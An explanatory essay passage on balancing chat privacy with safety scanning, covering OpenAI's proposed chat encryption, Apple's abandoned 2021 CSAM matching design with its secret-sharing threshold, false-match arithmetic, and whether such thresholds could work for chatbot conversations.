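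In November 2025, while fighting the order to hand over 20 million chats, OpenAI announced client-side encryption for ChatGPT as part of its "long-term roadmap." OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) promised more details "in the very near future." A year later, the company apparently hasn't released the encryption. In October 2026 it launched locked chats, which use a four-digit PIN to hide selected conversations from someone who borrows the user's laptop. Tronco (2026) reports in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* that the feature adds no end-to-end encryption and doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps the chats.

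The November 2025 plan would make chats inaccessible "even to OpenAI" in ordinary use, but with a large exception. A small team of reviewers could still read chats that automated systems flag for threats to life, plans to harm others or cybersecurity threats. Some part of the system must therefore be able to release readable text. The essay on private AI clouds asks what would stop a company from later widening the criteria for release.

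Attestation partly addresses this problem. If the classifier and its threshold are part of the software that users' devices check, the company can't change either without changing the public hash. Outsiders would know that something had changed, though they might need the source code or the classifier itself to tell whether more chats would now reach a reviewer. The essay also proposes that the sealed system publish a verifiable count of how often it releases a conversation. The public would then know how many flagged chats people open, which OpenAI doesn't currently disclose.

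### Apple's 2021 design for photographs

In August 2021 Apple proposed to look for CSAM among pictures that people upload to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. It never switched the system on, but the design is still the clearest example of a company using mathematics to lock out its own reviewers. Apple's technical papers describe these steps:

1. Apple takes hashes of known CSAM from child-safety organizations, scrambles them with a secret key and puts the scrambled list on every iPhone. The phone can't read the list.
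2. Before uploading a photo, the phone computes its hash with a program called NeuralHash, which is meant to give the same result for a picture and a resized copy of it.
3. The phone attaches an encrypted "safety voucher" to the photo. The voucher contains the hash and a small, low-resolution copy of the picture. The encryption has two layers, and Apple's servers can remove the outer one only if the hash is on the list. The phone never learns whether it was.
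4. A key unique to the user's account locks the inner layer. Each matching voucher gives Apple one share of that key, and Apple needs about 30 shares to reconstruct it.
5. Once it has them, Apple can open the matching vouchers, but not the others. Its servers check the small copies with a second kind of hash, and a person looks at them. If they show CSAM, Apple disables the account and reports it to NCMEC.

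The fourth step uses a method called secret sharing. Suppose the threshold is two. Apple's software on the phone chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at a height equal to the key. Each share is one point on the line. Lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so one share reveals nothing about the key. Two points determine the line and therefore the key. For a threshold of 30, the software uses a polynomial of degree 29, a curve that takes 30 points to determine.

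Nobody at Apple could open the vouchers of a user with fewer than 30 matches, even under a court order. Apple also couldn't count that user's matches accurately, because phones would occasionally send fake ones.

This system would probably not have flagged the San Francisco father's medical photographs, because they were new and so matched nothing on the list. It would have missed newly made abuse images for the same reason.

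### What the threshold does to false matches

Suppose someone has 10,000 harmless photographs, and each has a one in a million chance of falsely matching the list. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

The chance of at least k false matches is very close to 0.01^k / k!, where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. It shrinks fast as k rises. The last column of the table below shows how many innocent people would reach a human reviewer if a billion people each had 10,000 photographs.

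| False matches needed before anyone can look | Chance for one innocent user | Innocent users exposed, out of a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | about 10 million |
| 2 | 0.005% | about 50,000 |
| 3 | 0.00002% | about 165 |
| 30 | less than 1 in 10⁹² | none |

Apple assumed the same one-in-a-million error rate, although NeuralHash had wrongly matched only three of 100 million photos in its test. It wanted the chance of wrongly flagging a given account to be below one in a trillion per year. For a library of 10,000 pictures, a threshold of five matches would achieve that. Apple chose 30 partly because it based the calculation on a library larger than any user had.

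The figures in the table are correct only if false matches are independent. People often take many nearly identical pictures in a row, and if one of them falsely matches, the rest may too. Suppose the 10,000 photographs consist of about 333 bursts of 30, each burst shares one hash, and the system counts every copy separately. A single falsely matching burst would then produce 30 false matches, and the chance of at least one such burst is about one in 3,000. Out of a billion users, about 333,000 would be exposed. A system can prevent this by counting each set of near-duplicates once, but only if its designers anticipate the problem.

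### Why Apple dropped it

Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and made two unrelated pictures with the same hash. A prankster could have used this method to send someone innocent pictures that would count as matches. Apple answered that the extracted version wasn't final, and that the second hash on its servers would catch such tricks.

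Apple found it harder to answer the objection that the list of images could be changed. The matching method would work equally well for a protest poster or a banned cartoon, and users couldn't tell what their phones were looking for because Apple had scrambled the hashes. Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, Princeton researchers who had built a similar system, warned that a government could have it repurposed for censorship just by swapping the list. More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan.

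Apple promised to refuse government demands to scan for other material. It would include only hashes that at least two child-safety organizations under different governments had supplied, and it would publish a fingerprint of the list so that users could check that everyone had the same one. Its reviewers would also notice if the matches weren't CSAM. These measures would make it much harder to add other material secretly. But a country can openly pass a law that requires such scanning, and a company that has already built the scanner can no longer say it lacks the means to comply.

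Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to a child-safety group, Apple made the same argument as its critics, writing that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance."

Dropping the plan also probably left CSAM undetected. In 2023 Apple sent NCMEC 267 reports, while Google sent about 1.5 million. Their services differ, and many of Google's reports may have produced no results, but Apple is unlikely to have had thousands of times less CSAM on its systems.

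### Whether a threshold would work for conversations

A threshold could carry over directly to images that people upload to a chatbot, because a list of known CSAM exists. No such list exists for threats, so each message would have to go through a classifier, whose mistakes cluster around particular people.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 1,000, and each user writes 2,000 messages a year. If the errors fell at random, a harmless user would collect about two false flags a year, and the chance of collecting 30 would be less than one in 10²⁴. Now suppose that one user in 200 writes crime fiction, and that the classifier wrongly flags 20% of those users' messages and no one else's. The average is still one message in 1,000, but each crime writer collects about 400 false flags a year and passes the 30-flag threshold in about a month. Among 100 million users, reviewers could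 open the chats of 500,000 crime writers.

The threshold would also miss some of the people it was meant to catch. Apple could accept missing anyone with fewer than 30 known images because collectors often have many more. But someone planning a real attack might send no more than two worrying messages, the same number as the man who wrote that his wife's lawyer "has it coming."

Lowering the threshold to one for the most serious messages would catch him, but the secret sharing would then add no protection, and his privacy would depend entirely on the classifier, as it does now.

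Thresholds work better for repetitive harms, such as spam and bulk fraud. An attacker who sends hundreds of versions of one forbidden request would soon pass a threshold of 30, and few harmless users would do the same. The software could also count separate kinds of evidence instead of messages, so that a threat, a named target and a question about security cameras each counted toward the threshold. That might separate people planning violence from people who are just angry, but it could also flag someone writing a thriller that contains all three.

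Apple could hide its list of hashes from the user's phone, but a text classifier that runs on the phone is much harder to hide. Anyone who extracted it could rewrite a message until it passed, as programmers did with images for NeuralHash.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Who can read the conversation | Harm the checks can catch | Can an outsider verify the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-retention contract | Nobody at the AI company, apart from images flagged as possible CSAM | Harm visible in a single request | Barely; customers rely on the contract and any audits |
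| Encrypted history in the customer's storage | The customer's staff | Patterns across about a month | Partly; the customer controls the storage but not the scanning software |
| Sealed hardware that saves nothing | Only the user, unless the seal fails | Harm visible in one session, which the chatbot can refuse but nobody can report | Partly; this requires working logs, source code and reproducible builds |
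| Saved history encrypted with the user's key | The user, and potentially the company while it processes a message | Harm visible as each message arrives | Partly; outsiders can inspect the app but not what the server copies |
| Apple's on-device matching | Apple's reviewers, who see small copies of matching photos after about 30 matches | Known images only | The mathematics, yes; the contents of the list, no |

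Every method that keeps staff from reading chats also makes the safety software harder to test, because nobody can check a random sample of unflagged chats for missed threats. The company would have to rely on invented conversations or on volunteers, and few people planning violence would volunteer their chats. Apple could test NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary photographs because a false match with a known image is easy to recognize, whereas a missed threat is much harder to recognize.
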